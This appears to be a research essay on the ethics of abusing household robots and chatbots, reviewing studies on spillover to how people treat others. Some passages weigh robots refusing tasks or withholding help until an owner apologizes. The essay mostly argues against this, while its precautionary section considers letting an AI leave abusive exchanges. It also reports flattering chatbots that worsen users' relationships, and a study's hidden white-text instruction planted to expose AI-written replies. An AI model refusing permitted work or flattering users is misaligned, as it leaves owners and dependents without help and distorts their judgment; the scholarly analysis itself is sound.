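Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who work on the ethics of computing, think that comparing robots to animals misleads people. According to the University of Bergen's summary of their paper, they accept that both can assist or harm people, learn through training and inspire attachment. But robots, unlike animals, do not suffer, and Johnson and Verdicchio think that talk of a future robot's suffering could only be a metaphor.

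Their case against the indirect argument rests only partly on that claim. They also doubt that violence to animals makes people violent to humans, since farmers and slaughterhouse workers do violence of a sort to animals without attacking other people. And they argue that even if violence to robots were shown to carry over to humans, nobody would be forced to protect robots. Companies could instead make them less humanoid and remove any signs of suffering, which isn't possible with dogs.

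Flattery answers the objection about suffering by returning to Kant, who didn't count the dog's pain as the reason to spare it. Kant's argument depends on a dog's reactions looking like a person's, and a robot's reactions can too. This reply successfully defends the form of the argument, but it doesn't show that cruelty to robots spreads to people. Flattery also wants to use the link between animal abuse and violence against people as suggestive evidence about robots, though he concedes that researchers have established a correlation without showing which way the cause runs. Danaher's suggestion to drop the comparison with animals is better, because whether cruelty to robots spreads to people depends on evidence about robots.

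Computer scientist Joanna Bryson gave a 2010 chapter the deliberately provocative title "Robots should be slaves". As Flattery summarizes it, she argues that robots should be property and nothing more, and that treating them like people dehumanizes people and diverts care and resources from those who need them. She thinks designers have a duty not to build a robot that can both suffer and be owned, though she doesn't claim that such a robot is impossible.

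Her concern would apply to a lonely man who apologizes to his household robot after every sharp word and worries at night about its feelings. He has taken on a needless burden. If he has a wife and apologizes to her less often than to the robot, the robot has also made the household worse.

Bryson's argument is strong against a robot that demands consideration for itself. It is weaker against discouraging mistreatment in general, because a rule about an object can exist for the sake of people. Swimming pools, for example, forbid running on wet tiles so that people don't get hurt. A household could likewise object to a father screaming at the robot and still maintain that the robot is a tool.

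### Venting, fiction and games

Some people think mistreating a robot could do good. If a man comes home furious, it may be better for him to shout at a machine than at his children. BBC Science Focus considers whether lifelike robots that writhe and scream could provide an outlet for violent behaviour, but also whether a child who grows up kicking a robot dog might find it easier to kick a real one.

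Anyone who defends venting at robots must accept that robots affect how people behave. As Sparrow notes in passing, the claim that acting out a fantasy with a robot makes someone less likely to act it out in reality assumes that the robot has a causal effect. Both sides then need evidence about the direction of that effect. The venting argument also covers only the person who might otherwise be the target. In a small flat, a man who screams at the robot instead of at his children may still frighten them.

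The comparison with fiction is harder to answer. Millions of people run over pedestrians in *Grand Theft Auto* and still drive carefully. People also hate fictional villains and watch films full of murder, and hardly anyone thinks a character in the story should tell them off for it. If people can keep imaginary violence separate from the rest of their lives, they can presumably do the same with mistreatment of a robot they know is a machine.

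Defenders of the indirect argument reply that a robot has a body. Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott (2019), in *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, ask readers to imagine a robot that struggles, staggers, tries to flee and asks bystanders for help. They think it could draw out pity or cruelty in a way that fictional characters do not. Flattery adds that the evidence on games is less reassuring than people assume. In 2020 the American Psychological Association linked violent games to more aggression and less empathy, although other research has found no such link. The lack of proof about serious violence means little, because no ethics board would approve an experiment to see whether players assault someone.

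Mistreating a household robot also differs from mistreating a character in a video game because the game is separate from the player's ordinary life. The player starts it, follows its rules and turns it off. An owner who calls his robot a worthless idiot usually means it, and he is reacting to a real event, such as a broken plate, in the kitchen where he talks to his family. The comparison with games is therefore weakest for angry abuse. It is much stronger for a teenager who stages a mock sword fight with the robot, and a robot that objected to the sword fight would be a nuisance.

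### The owner's liberty

An owner can accept that his conduct is ugly and still argue that it is nobody else's business. He bought the robot, he is in his own home, and a free society lets people treat their possessions badly. Coghlan and colleagues suggest that anti-cruelty laws for robots may be excessive in a liberal society.

The moral premise of the indirect argument strengthens this objection. Flattery notes that if people should avoid everything that makes them more likely to treat others badly, that would seem to rule out a third drink and perhaps stressful jobs such as policing. He replies that only very lifelike robots are a serious concern, and that every moral principle raises the problem of how much to enforce it. This reply is fair, but it doesn't resolve the owner's complaint.

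The argument that owners should be free to do as they like at home is strongest against laws that forbid mistreating robots. It is weaker against a robot that says "please don't", because an owner loses no freedom by hearing a sentence he dislikes, and companies are free to sell robots that object. A robot that stops cooking dinner until its owner apologizes is closer to coercion, particularly if he depends on it. Liberty at home also belongs to everyone who lives there, so a wife or lodger who has to listen to the abuse has a claim to a peaceful home too.

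### Making robots look less human

If the problem comes from how lifelike the robot is, a company could make it less lifelike. Flattery thinks anyone who accepts the indirect argument should prefer this solution, because he sees little sense in building machines that put people at moral risk and then protecting the machines. Under his proposed principle, "Minimize Sentient Appearance", designers would keep signs of feeling to a minimum unless they had a good moral reason to include them, such as a robot's role in health care.

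The principle requires more than honesty about what the robot is. A transparent panel showing its circuits would satisfy a ban on deception, but people would still react if the robot cowered. Danaher doubts how far designers can prevent such reactions, because people see a mind in almost anything that appears to act on its own, and a robot that didn't act on its own would be useless.

Nazir, Lebrun and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the acceptability of social robots*, recommend unhumanlike robots for a different reason. They suspect that people compare their own abilities with a robot's and bully it if it does badly, much as animals compete for rank. People would not compare themselves this way with a robot that moves in ways no human can. To test this, they drew 16 cartoon robots that walked, hopped, rolled or floated, and handled objects with fingers, pincers, magnets or a kind of levitation.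 They asked 31 people to predict whether a group of humans would include, ignore, exclude or attack each one.

Among the robots whose movements a human could copy, the less human ones were less welcome. For example, the hopping robot with pincers was less welcome than the walking robot with fingers. The least human robots were the most welcome when nobody could copy their movements. The result fits Bartneck and Hu's finding that people hit a clumsy robot more often, but it rests on a few people's guesses about cartoons, and nobody sells floating housekeeping robots.

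The two proposals could also conflict. Nazir and colleagues want fewer attacks, while Flattery wants robots whose treatment matters less. Owners might abuse a plainer machine more because it seems more mindless, even though each insult would mean less. That may be a good trade for an owner who lives alone, but it may not be for a child in the next room, who hears the shouting whatever the robot looks like.

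### Whether the robot should be the one to object

If one of these arguments succeeds and mistreating a household robot is bad, then somebody has a reason to discourage it. Showing that the robot should do so requires a further argument, which most of them don't provide. Flattery, for instance, discusses what people, laws and designers should do, but not whether the robot should speak up.

Other people are often better placed than the robot to object to mistreatment. BBC Science Focus describes a man who noticed that a colleague was unusually abusive to the company's chatbot and wondered whether to treat it as a matter for human resources. He didn't expect the chatbot to deal with it. A spouse or friend can also object, and they know much better than the robot whether the owner is joking, grieving or dangerous.

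The robot also lacks the standing that gives a human objection its force. When a cleaner says "don't speak to me like that", she speaks as the person wronged. A robot that uses the same words either claims an injury that nobody has shown it can suffer, or passes on the opinion of a company that the owner never invited to judge him. If it says he has hurt its feelings, it probably deceives him, and it breaks Flattery's principle by making itself seem more sentient. Saying "Anna can hear you", when she can, avoids both problems because it appeals to concern for someone who certainly has feelings.

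On the other side, a robot that chats all day cannot respond neutrally to abuse. Unlike a dustbin's silence, its cheerful apology to "you worthless idiot" is a reply that somebody designed. In Carnegie Council's *What Robots Represent and Why it Matters, with Robert Sparrow*, Sparrow argues that designing a robot also means designing its user, as when a factory fences people off from its machines. A company that sells a perfectly patient robot has also made a choice about its users. This choice looks worst on the expressive ground, because a servantlike figure that thanks its owner for humiliating it completes the humiliation.

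A company could address that worry by having the robot carry on with the dishes without apologising or lecturing the owner. To justify a rebuke, the company would also have to show that rebukes improve the owner's behaviour, or at least protect someone, more often than they provoke him. It would need even stronger evidence to have the robot refuse tasks or withdraw, because either could leave a dependent parent without help.

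Unlike the other arguments, the precautionary one doesn't depend on how the AI's objection affects the owner. If the AI did have interests, abuse would harm it, and it might be the only one in the house able to say so. That would be a reason to let it leave an abusive exchange even if the owner learned nothing.

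## Whether mistreating machines changes how adults treat people

The indirect argument depends on the claim that mistreating a robot causes its owner to treat people worse. The experiment that comes closest to testing this in adults used a chatbot instead of a robot and measured a single email written shortly afterward. In most of the other research, people saw or worked with a humanlike machine but weren't asked to mistreat it. It is therefore plausible that mistreating a machine affects how adults treat people minutes later, but it is unknown whether the effect lasts for months.

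### Five possible mechanisms

Kant thought the mechanism was habit. An owner who shouts whenever the robot drops something may come to shout whenever anything goes wrong. The effect should then grow over weeks and resemble what he has practised, so he would shout more at his wife but not necessarily tip waiters less. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues propose a milder version called "norm leakage", in which people get used to giving an obliging AI terse orders and then speak to each other the same way.

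Anger also outlasts its cause, though the mood should fade within hours. A man who has just screamed at a robot may snap at his daughter because he is still angry, but he might have done the same after screaming at a jammed drawer. A rude exchange may also leave rude ideas in a person's mind. Scientific American's *Rude Behavior Spreads Like a Disease* describes an experiment on this, in which a researcher berated a latecomer in front of the participants.

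Mistreating a robot may also weaken norms about how to treat people. If an owner insults the robot and it answers cheerfully, he may conclude that insults are acceptable in his house. In that case the robot's reaction matters as much as the insult, and a robot that objected might prevent the harm.

The owner's regard for human minds could also fall. Even a perfectly polite owner who lives with a machine that seems to have feelings, and that he can switch off, may start to see people as a little more like machines.

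The venting argument relies on the release of anger, which predicts the opposite of the other four. Releasing anger could help only people who were already angry.

One large experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers would annoy half the participants, perhaps by having a robot ruin a task they had nearly finished. They would then randomly assign all participants to insult the robot, insult a faulty printer, correct the robot calmly or sit quietly. The robot would look and talk like a person for some participants and like an appliance for others, and it would either put up with the insults or object. Everyone would later deal with a person who had made a mistake, once after ten minutes and again after a week. Some would repeat their assigned activity every day in between.

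If bad mood were the cause, insulting a printer would make people treat others as badly as insulting the robot would, and both effects would be gone a week later. If habit were the cause, the effect would grow with repetition. If loosened norms were the cause, people would become harsher mainly when the robot had not objected to the insults. If insulting the robot released anger, annoyed people who had insulted it would be kinder afterward than annoyed people who had sat quietly. If dealing with a humanlike robot lowered people's regard for human minds, the effect should appear even among those who had corrected it calmly.

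Nobody has run this experiment, and it would be expensive because researchers would need about 250 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Blaming a chatbot, then writing to a subordinate

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, recruited 200 Americans who supervised other people at work. They randomly assigned each supervisor to praise OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, blame it, show anger towards it or stay neutral.

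Participants first asked the model to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had caused health complaints. They then asked it twice to improve the draft, in their assigned tone. Those in the praise group told it to feel proud of its work, and those in the blame group told it to feel ashamed. A second task, about whether the company should warn its customers and risk 200 jobs, followed the same pattern.

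After some filler questions, the participants answered an email from a subordinate called Jamie, who admitted to forgetting a critical test before a product release. They had five minutes to write 50 to 100 words without using AI. To detect AI use, Bernays and colleagues hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and they dropped the 19 replies that contained it. Two raters who did not know each writer's group scored the 151 emails in the analysis on a scale of 1 to 5.

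| What raters scored | After blame: mean (SD) | After praise: mean (SD) | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 (1.47) | 1.38 (0.81) | 0.70 |
| Hostility | 2.08 (1.38) | 1.21 (0.59) | 0.82 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 (1.78) | 1.61 (1.10) | 0.79 |

The last column assumes equal group sizes. For negative emotion, the pooled standard deviation is then √((1.47² + 0.81²) / 2), or about 1.19, so the gap of 0.83 is 0.70 standard deviations. This is a large effect for such a small intervention. But equal groups would have had only about 38 people each, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 standard deviations. The emails were also fairly mild on average, even after blame.

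Some of the statistics also look wrong. Bernays and colleagues report t values of 3.68 for hostility and 3.71 for disappointment, both with a p value of 0.013. T values that large would normally have much smaller p values.

The more serious problem is that the differences Bernays and colleagues report are between blame and praise, not between blame and a neutral tone. Praising the model may have made people kinder to Jamie while blaming it did nothing. That would be a reason to encourage politeness to robots, but not to object to insults. They also report no effect of anger on the emails, although the anger group was the closest to an owner who shouts.

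Participants who told the chatbot to feel ashamed were also following the researchers' instructions and may have felt no contempt, so the experiment could understate the effect of real contempt. It could also overstate the effect, because participants spent several minutes criticising poor work in an assigned tone before responding to someone else's poor work. Some may have assumed that the researchers wanted the same tone again.

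Because participants wrote the email so soon afterwards, a lingering mood or a looser sense of what was acceptable could explain the result as well as the start of a habit could. Jamie was also fictional, so participants wrote what they thought they would say to a subordinate, and no real person had to read it.

### When anger gets better answers

In the same experiment, people who showed anger got better work out of the model than people who stayed neutral, a result that may matter more to a robot company. Four raters scored how much the model improved its public statement over the two rounds, again from 1 to 5. The average was 3.53 after anger and 2.84 after a neutral tone.

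An owner who gets better work from a robot by shouting is rewarded for it, and so practises shouting at whoever does the housework, whether or not he feels any contempt for the robot. He may do the same if the robot doesn't improve but he thinks it does. Some of Rossmy and colleagues' participants believed that punishment was teaching a robot that moved at random.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* that a team at Penn State gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in tones from very polite to very rude. The model answered 84.8% correctly when the prompts were very rude, four percentage points more than when they were very polite.

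In the experiment by Bernays and colleagues, anger and praise both improved the model's score. Praise produced the highest score, 3.70, while blame (3.32) did not differ significantly from neutral. An owner who happened to try praise first could therefore learn to encourage the robot instead of shouting at it. The results for anger and praise come from one model, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. A company could give its own robot the same instructions in a calm voice and an angry one, and retrain it if the angry voice produced better work.

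### Curt commands to voice assistants

Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *Thank You, Siri*, studied whether the way adults treat digital assistants in everyday life affects how they treat each other. They surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and how polite they were to assistants such as Siri and Alexa. According to BYU Marriott, the business school where Gaskin worked, they expected to find an effect. They found little reason to worry that ordering assistants about makes adults ruder.

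This is useful evidence against the broadest fear, that every owner who omits "please" will become ruder, but it is weaker evidence about abuse. A curt "lights off" to a speaker is efficient and expresses no contempt. A sample of 274 could also easily miss a correlation much below 0.17. Finally, the assistants of 2019 held no real conversation and had no bodies that owners could physically abuse.

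The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the correlation that Strait and colleagues found on Twitter, because they looked at people who had sent abuse, while Burton and Gaskin studied everyday manners. Both results would follow if hostile people abuse machines and people alike, and if giving a machine curt commands is unrelated to how someone treats people. Burton and Gaskin didn't assign anyone to be rude either, so their result cannot show what rudeness to a machine causes.

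*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) is similarly cautious. It notes that people often compare insults aimed at AI assistants with cyberbullying and the harassment of customer service staff. An insult to an assistant hurts nobody directly, so the comparison depends largely on whether users go on to insult people, and the evidence for that is unclear.

### Machines that seem to have minds

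The Princeton psychologists Guingrich and Graziano set out the fullest theory of carry-over in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that people use mental models, or schemas, to deal with other minds. In their view, if a machine seems conscious, whether or not it is, people apply much the same schema to it as to a human, and how they act while using that schema can affect how they treat humans later.

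They distinguish two possible effects of mistreating a machine: "relief", which makes a person less likely to mistreat people, and "practice", which makes a person more likely to. They think practice is better supported, though much of their evidence concerns how children talk to voice assistants.

Under their theory, carry-over from robots to people depends on seeing a mind in the machine. Keijsers and Bartneck found that people were more aggressive towards robots to which they attributed less mind. If the theory is right, carry-over should therefore be weakest among the people who abuse robots most. The greater concern would be an owner who believes that his robot can feel and mistreats it anyway.

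Guingrich and Graziano's article reviews other people's research and contains no new experiment. The experiments relevant to their theory mostly test what happens when people see or use a humanlike machine.

*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) reports five studies. In the first, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also somewhat more willing to support harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms. Their support averaged 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 in the parkour group (d = 0.38).

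Kim and McGill explain this by assimilation. People see a machine that seems to have feelings as closer to human, but they still rank it below a person, and this also lowers their idea of a person. In a later experiment, 280 people read that AI was either very good or poor at understanding emotions, then rated a typical stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human). The average rating was 78 among those who had read that AI was very good at understanding emotions and 83 among the others.

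The same people then read about dehumanizing working conditions at Amazon and chose whether they wanted an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a prize draw. About 65% of those who had read about emotionally capable AI chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In the last experiment, 331 people could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff. About 37% donated it after reading about an emotionally sensitive virtual assistant, compared with about 50% after reading about a plainer one.

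These are real choices, but small ones, and Kim and McGill measured them right after a short text. Preferring an Amazon card to a Costco card is also very different from bullying one's wife.

Two of the other experiments suggest how a designer might avoid the effect. A medical program that seemed intelligent but unfeeling did not lower people's view of humans, while a virtual therapist did. When Kim and McGill described the dancing robot as having X-ray and infrared vision, participants instead saw more humanity in people, apparently because the robot was now too different from humans to compare with them. A company that makes its robot whimper to discourage kicking could therefore do some harm by making the robot seem to feel.

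In *New dyads?* (2023), Spaccatini, Corlito and Sacchi found effects in both directions. They showed 269 people, mostly young Italian women, a picture of a robot that looked either humanlike or like an object. Some also exchanged a few scripted messages with it. Everyone then saw a photograph of a man in serious trouble on a mountain and rated their empathy for him on a seven-point scale.

People who had seen the humanlike robot felt slightly less empathy for the climber (4.73 against 4.97). But people who had chatted with either robot felt more than those who had not (5.04 against 4.64). Spaccatini and colleagues link the difference to what participants believed about the robot's mind. Those who thought it could plan and act felt more empathy for the climber, and those who thought it had feelings felt less. This agrees with Kim and McGill that it is a robot's apparent feelings that lower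 people's regard for humans. But this is a single experiment, and Spaccatini and colleagues measured those beliefs without manipulating them separately.

Working with a machine may also make people harsher judges. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024), 1,261 participants across two studies did a creative task with a partner and then rated someone else's work. According to Gu and colleagues, the partner was always GPT-4, but some participants thought it was a person called Alex. Those who knew they had worked with an AI rated the other person's work more harshly (d = 0.24) and had also been more demanding towards their partner.

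Nobody told the participants to be demanding, so this is the closest thing to evidence that spontaneous bad manners carry over. But Tey and colleagues assigned people a type of partner, not a way of speaking, so the demanding language may not have caused the harsher ratings.

How a machine treats people can also affect how they treat each other. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), people played economic games with bots or humans and then with new human partners. Participants whose first partner had been uncooperative cooperated less with the next person, even when that first partner was a bot. Playing with bots also reduced empathic concern and perspective-taking. This is indirect evidence about robot mistreatment, since the bots treated people badly rather than the reverse.

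| Work | What people did to the machine | Mistreatment or exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Bernays and colleagues | Blamed it or showed anger, as instructed | Mistreatment |
| Burton and Gaskin | Spoke to assistants in their usual way | Everyday rudeness, not assigned |
| Kim and McGill | Watched it or read about it | Exposure |
| Spaccatini and colleagues | Looked at a picture, and in some cases chatted | Exposure |
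| Tey and colleagues | Worked with it on a task | Exposure |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Nothing, since the article is a theory and review | Neither |

People may also hold separate standards for machines and humans, which would limit how much mistreating a robot affects their treatment of people. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people behave less prosocially towards artificial agents than towards humans. In a ball-tossing game, for example, participants tried to make up for the exclusion of an artificial player, but less than they do for an excluded human. Someone who already treats the two differently may continue to do so after swearing at a robot.

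### Video games, venting and animal cruelty

Because research on robots is so thin, people on both sides borrow evidence from older debates.

Violent video games are the best-studied case of people practising harm on something that isn't real. *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people. Greater exposure to violent games predicted slightly more aggression later, even allowing for how aggressive the players were at the start. The standardised effect was about 0.11, and 0.08 after further controls. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) combined 28 studies and found an effect of 0.06, which Drummond and colleagues consider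 too small to matter.

The two teams disagree more about how to interpret the effect than about its size. An effect of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the differences in aggression between people. If mistreating robots had a similar effect, most families would never notice it in one owner, but it could add up across millions of homes.

Abusing a robot could easily have a smaller or larger effect on how adults treat people than playing violent games does. It could be smaller because players spend hundreds of hours on violence much worse than a kick, while an owner might abuse his robot for a minute a week. The game studies also followed children and teenagers, whose habits may be easier to change than a 45-year-old's. But the effect could be larger because an owner's anger is real, while a player is usually having fun.

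Experiments on venting test more directly whether releasing anger reduces it. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with more than 10,000 participants. Calming activities such as deep breathing and meditation reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that raise arousal, such as hitting a bag or jogging, had an average effect of only 0.02 standard deviations.

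Screaming at a robot therefore probably won't help an owner calm down, and he would do better to sit and breathe. Guingrich and Graziano argue that venting can even increase aggression, and some experiments have found this, but the average result across experiments suggests that it more often has no effect.

The main weakness in comparing robots to punching bags is that punching bags don't react. Guingrich and Graziano describe a proposal by Luria and colleagues for "cathartic objects" that respond to abuse. One is a cushion that vibrates when someone stabs it with a sharp tool, and shakes harder with each added tool until all the tools fall out. Luria thinks a reaction like this gives more relief than an ordinary pillow can. But it might equally make the abuse more rewarding. Guingrich and Graziano found little if any evidence that mistreating a machine makes anyone kinder to people.

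Cruelty to animals is the closest parallel in form to robot mistreatment, since a dog also lives in the house and reacts to a kick. In *The Relationship of Animal Abuse to Violence and Other Forms of Antisocial Behavior*, Arluke, Levin and colleagues (1999) compared 153 people who had a record of animal abuse with 153 of their neighbours. The abusers were more likely to have committed violent crimes, but also property and drug offences. Their cruelty to animals was no more likely to come before the violence than after it.

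That pattern fits a general disregard for rules better than it fits the idea that cruelty to animals is practice for cruelty to people. Sweeney's objection implies that the case is even weaker for robots, because people who abuse them can believe they are not ignoring any pain.

### The missing studies of robots in homes

Recent experiments with physical robots have mostly measured what onlookers think. Yang and colleagues measured viewers' anger at videos of robot abuse, but not the later conduct of anyone who had abused a robot. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) compared reactions to the treatment of a robot, a smart speaker and a tablet. About 52% of participants thought the speaker had been mistreated, compared with 42% for the robot and 33% for the tablet. A robot's body does not automatically make mistreatment look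 worse, so findings about voice assistants may be more relevant to robots than they seem.

Some studies have found that a robot's kindness carries over into how people treat other people. *Moral spillover in human-AI interaction*, a review by Manoli and Pauketat for the Sentience Institute, describes one in which people whom a robot had hugged donated more to charities for humans. In another, people who had dealt with a generous robot shared more with other people than those who had dealt with a less generous one. In both studies the robot was kind to the person, so they don't show that owners who are kind to their robots become kinder, or that cruel owners become crueller.

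Longer experiments are feasible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a three-week study of people who talked to a flattering chatbot. By the end they were less satisfied with their real social lives, and nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports a separate finding that people who had used a flattering chatbot were less likely to apologise or make amends. Neither finding involved abusing the chatbot, so a robot that agrees with everything its owner says might make him harder to live with even if he treats it well.

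Nobody has published a long-term study of whether mistreating a robot at home changes how adults treat people. Telling owners to abuse their robots for six months would be unethical if doing so makes them treat people worse. Researchers could instead randomly give some households a robot that tolerates insults and others a robot that objects, then ask family members each week how everyone had spoken to each other. This would also show whether objecting helps, which is what a company needs to know when deciding how its robots should respond.

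Testing whether a robot's objections change how its owner treats people would take a very large number of robots, because most owners may never mistreat theirs. Suppose that one owner in ten does, and that the objections improve how those owners treat people by 0.24 standard deviations, the effect size in Tey and colleagues' experiments. The average difference between households with robots that object and households with robots that don't would then be only 0.024 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 27,000 households in each group to detect it reliably. That is several times the number of early bookings for NEO. A workable study would have to recruit owners who already swear at their robots.

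## What children and other onlookers learn

Mistreating a robot may also affect people who see it happen. When the man in the example kicks his robot over a broken plate, his daughter sees the kick and what happens next. If nothing happens, she may conclude that kicking the robot is allowed, and perhaps that whoever does the housework has to put up with mistreatment. She may instead feel sorry for the robot and object if she sees it as a victim. Researchers have found both reactions in adults who watched short videos of strangers. The evidence on children comes mostly from studies of voice assistants, and little of it concerns abuse.

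### Permission and sympathy

People learn rules partly by watching what others do and what happens to them as a result, which psychologists call social learning. In the 1960s, Albert Bandura showed that young children who had watched an adult beat an inflatable doll often copied the blows. They copied fewer if they had also seen someone punish the adult. A child who sees her father kick a robot may well try it herself. Bandura's experiments are weaker evidence that she will kick her brother, because the children in them hit a doll rather than a person.

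Taeshik Gong, a marketing professor at Hanyang University in South Korea, studied how more than 500 adult volunteers responded to videos of a customer mistreating a service robot (*How do people react when seeing a robot being mistreated?*, 2025). Gong measured how willing the volunteers were to be rude themselves and how willing they were to help. One study also measured whether the scene made rudeness feel more permissible, and another measured whether the robot seemed like a victim.

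*Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes the two pathways Gong identified, both of which can follow from the same scene. In "behavioral contagion", witnesses come to see incivility as normal and may copy it. In the empathy pathway, they feel moral concern and become more inclined to help. A more humanlike robot drew more empathy and made people less willing to be rude. Contagion was weaker among people with a strong moral identity, who see being a good person as central to who they are.

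Gong measured what people said they would do after watching a video, which may differ from what they would do in a shop. He also suspects that contagion could spread to the treatment of human staff, and told Willing (2025), in *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture*, that normalized disrespect for robots "risks lowering the threshold for mistreatment of employees". A spread from robots to people would matter most in a home, but it is his prediction, not one of his results.

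Witnesses often side with a human victim. In experiments reported in *When Fellow Customers Behave Badly* (Hershcovis and Bhatnagar, 2017), customers who saw someone mistreat an employee supported the employee and left larger tips. A review of 158 studies of mistreatment at work found that observers tend to judge the perpetrator and feel for the victim, and may be as affected as the people involved (summarized in Carrier Management, 2025). This sympathy is less reliable when the victim is a robot, since many witnesses believe it cannot suffer.

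### Which witnesses feel for the robot

A robot still gets more sympathy than some other machines. In *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017), Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues had small groups choose which items to take onto a lifeboat after an imaginary shipwreck. An actor posing as a group member read the answers to either a small humanoid robot called Nao or a computer with a similar face on its screen. By design, the machine recorded two answers wrongly. The actor belittled the machine in half the groups and stayed neutral in the others.

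The analysis covered 80 people. After the same insults, participants thought the robot had been mistreated more than the computer, and felt more sympathy for it. They also attributed more emotion to the insulted robot than other participants did to a robot that was not insulted. But the robot waved and hid its face in its arm as if wiping away tears, so its gestures may explain the result as much as its body does. Each condition had only 20 people, who sat in groups of three or four, so the mood of one or two groups could have shifted the averages.

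*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* compared people's reactions to the abuse of different robots. Each of its 201 participants watched about 35 seconds of someone abusing one robot. Self-reported anger averaged 3.04 for a spider-like robot, 4.19 for a two-footed one and 4.12 for the most humanlike one. Software that read facial expressions through webcams detected the most anger at the abuse of the two-footed robot, even though viewers found it the eeriest. People who watched that robot also felt more guilt than those who watched the spider-like one, which the researchers interpret as discomfort at watching passively.

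The robots' appearance may not fully explain viewers' reactions, because each robot was attacked in a different way. Someone broke the spider robot's legs one by one, for example, while the two-footed robot was kicked and pushed over. The article also calls its most humanlike robot a humanoid in one place and four-legged in another, so it is unclear which features viewers were reacting to.

Some witnesses find robot abuse funny. In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues showed 417 people, mostly young adults, an 11-second video of a man shoving a victim against a table, then suffocating them with a plastic bag and a rope. The victim was a man, a woman, or a Nao robot presented as male or female.

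Viewers felt less distress and sympathy when the victim was a robot than when it was a human. Men, but not women or nonbinary viewers, found the attack on the robot funnier than the attack on a human. Men also found the robot attack funnier than the other viewers did (d = 0.64). Viewers were more distressed when the victim, whether human or robot, was presented as female.

Viewers who had experienced more psychological aggression in their relationships over the past year were also more upset by the video. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a woman whose husband has bullied her may be among those most disturbed when he mistreats the robot.

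Viewers who scored higher on hostile sexism, or who favoured social hierarchies, had less sympathy for the victim, even though they thought the victim was more capable of feeling pain. Making a robot seem able to suffer will therefore not make every witness sympathise with it.

### What children copy from a machine

*Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) cites research in which more than 40% of 14- and 15-year-olds' exchanges with a text-based teaching assistant were inappropriate, ranging from impolite to sexually explicit. It also cites evidence that children may see voice assistants as morally inferior to humans, which could help them keep separate manners for machines and people.

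Experts disagree about how much this matters. Burton and Gaskin found that digital assistants had little effect on young adults' manners, but according to Neuroscience News' *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?*, they expect a different result in children, whose habits are less settled. The University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* (2018) reports that many psychologists think politeness to assistants matters less than parents fear.

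*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct experiment. Twenty-two children aged five to ten met an animated character on a tablet, with a researcher secretly supplying its lines. The character told each child that it sometimes spoke very slowly and that saying the nonsense word "bungo" would speed it up. Fourteen children used the word the first time they needed it, and the others learned it after one to three reminders.

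Other speakers then slowed down too, without mentioning the word.

| Who spoke slowly | Children who said "bungo" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A second animated character | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| A parent in the laboratory | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| A parent at home | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 | 18% |

The children used the word matter-of-factly with the second character, but 11 of the 13 who used it with a parent in the laboratory did so playfully or affectionately. Several parents called it an inside joke. Six children asked why their parent was acting like a machine, and one protested, "You're turning into the robots!" With the researcher, most children waited for the slow question to end.

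Children can pick up a phrase from a machine and use it with a person within minutes, but they are selective about whom they say it to. If rude phrases spread in the same way, a child who gets used to barking orders at a robot may be more likely to bark at her parents than at her teacher, and families would notice a problem that schools did not.

The researcher always came after the parent, so the children may have tired of the word by then, which might explain some of the difference. But more of them used it later at home than with the researcher, so boredom is probably not the main reason. With only 22 children, the true share who would use the word with a stranger could be anywhere from about 5% to 40%.

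A bigger limitation is that "bungo" is harmless. The children had no rule against saying it, whereas most five-year-olds know they shouldn't call people stupid. That rule might stop an insult from spreading, or hearing the insult every day might weaken the rule. The experiment also tested what children learn from a machine, not from a parent shouting at one.

Children may be less ready to copy a machine's tone than its words. Science in Poland describes an experiment that tested whether children would imitate the style of a robot that refused, either politely or firmly, to let an experimenter take a photo. Most children spoke to the robot politely in both cases.

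### Rewards for saying "please"

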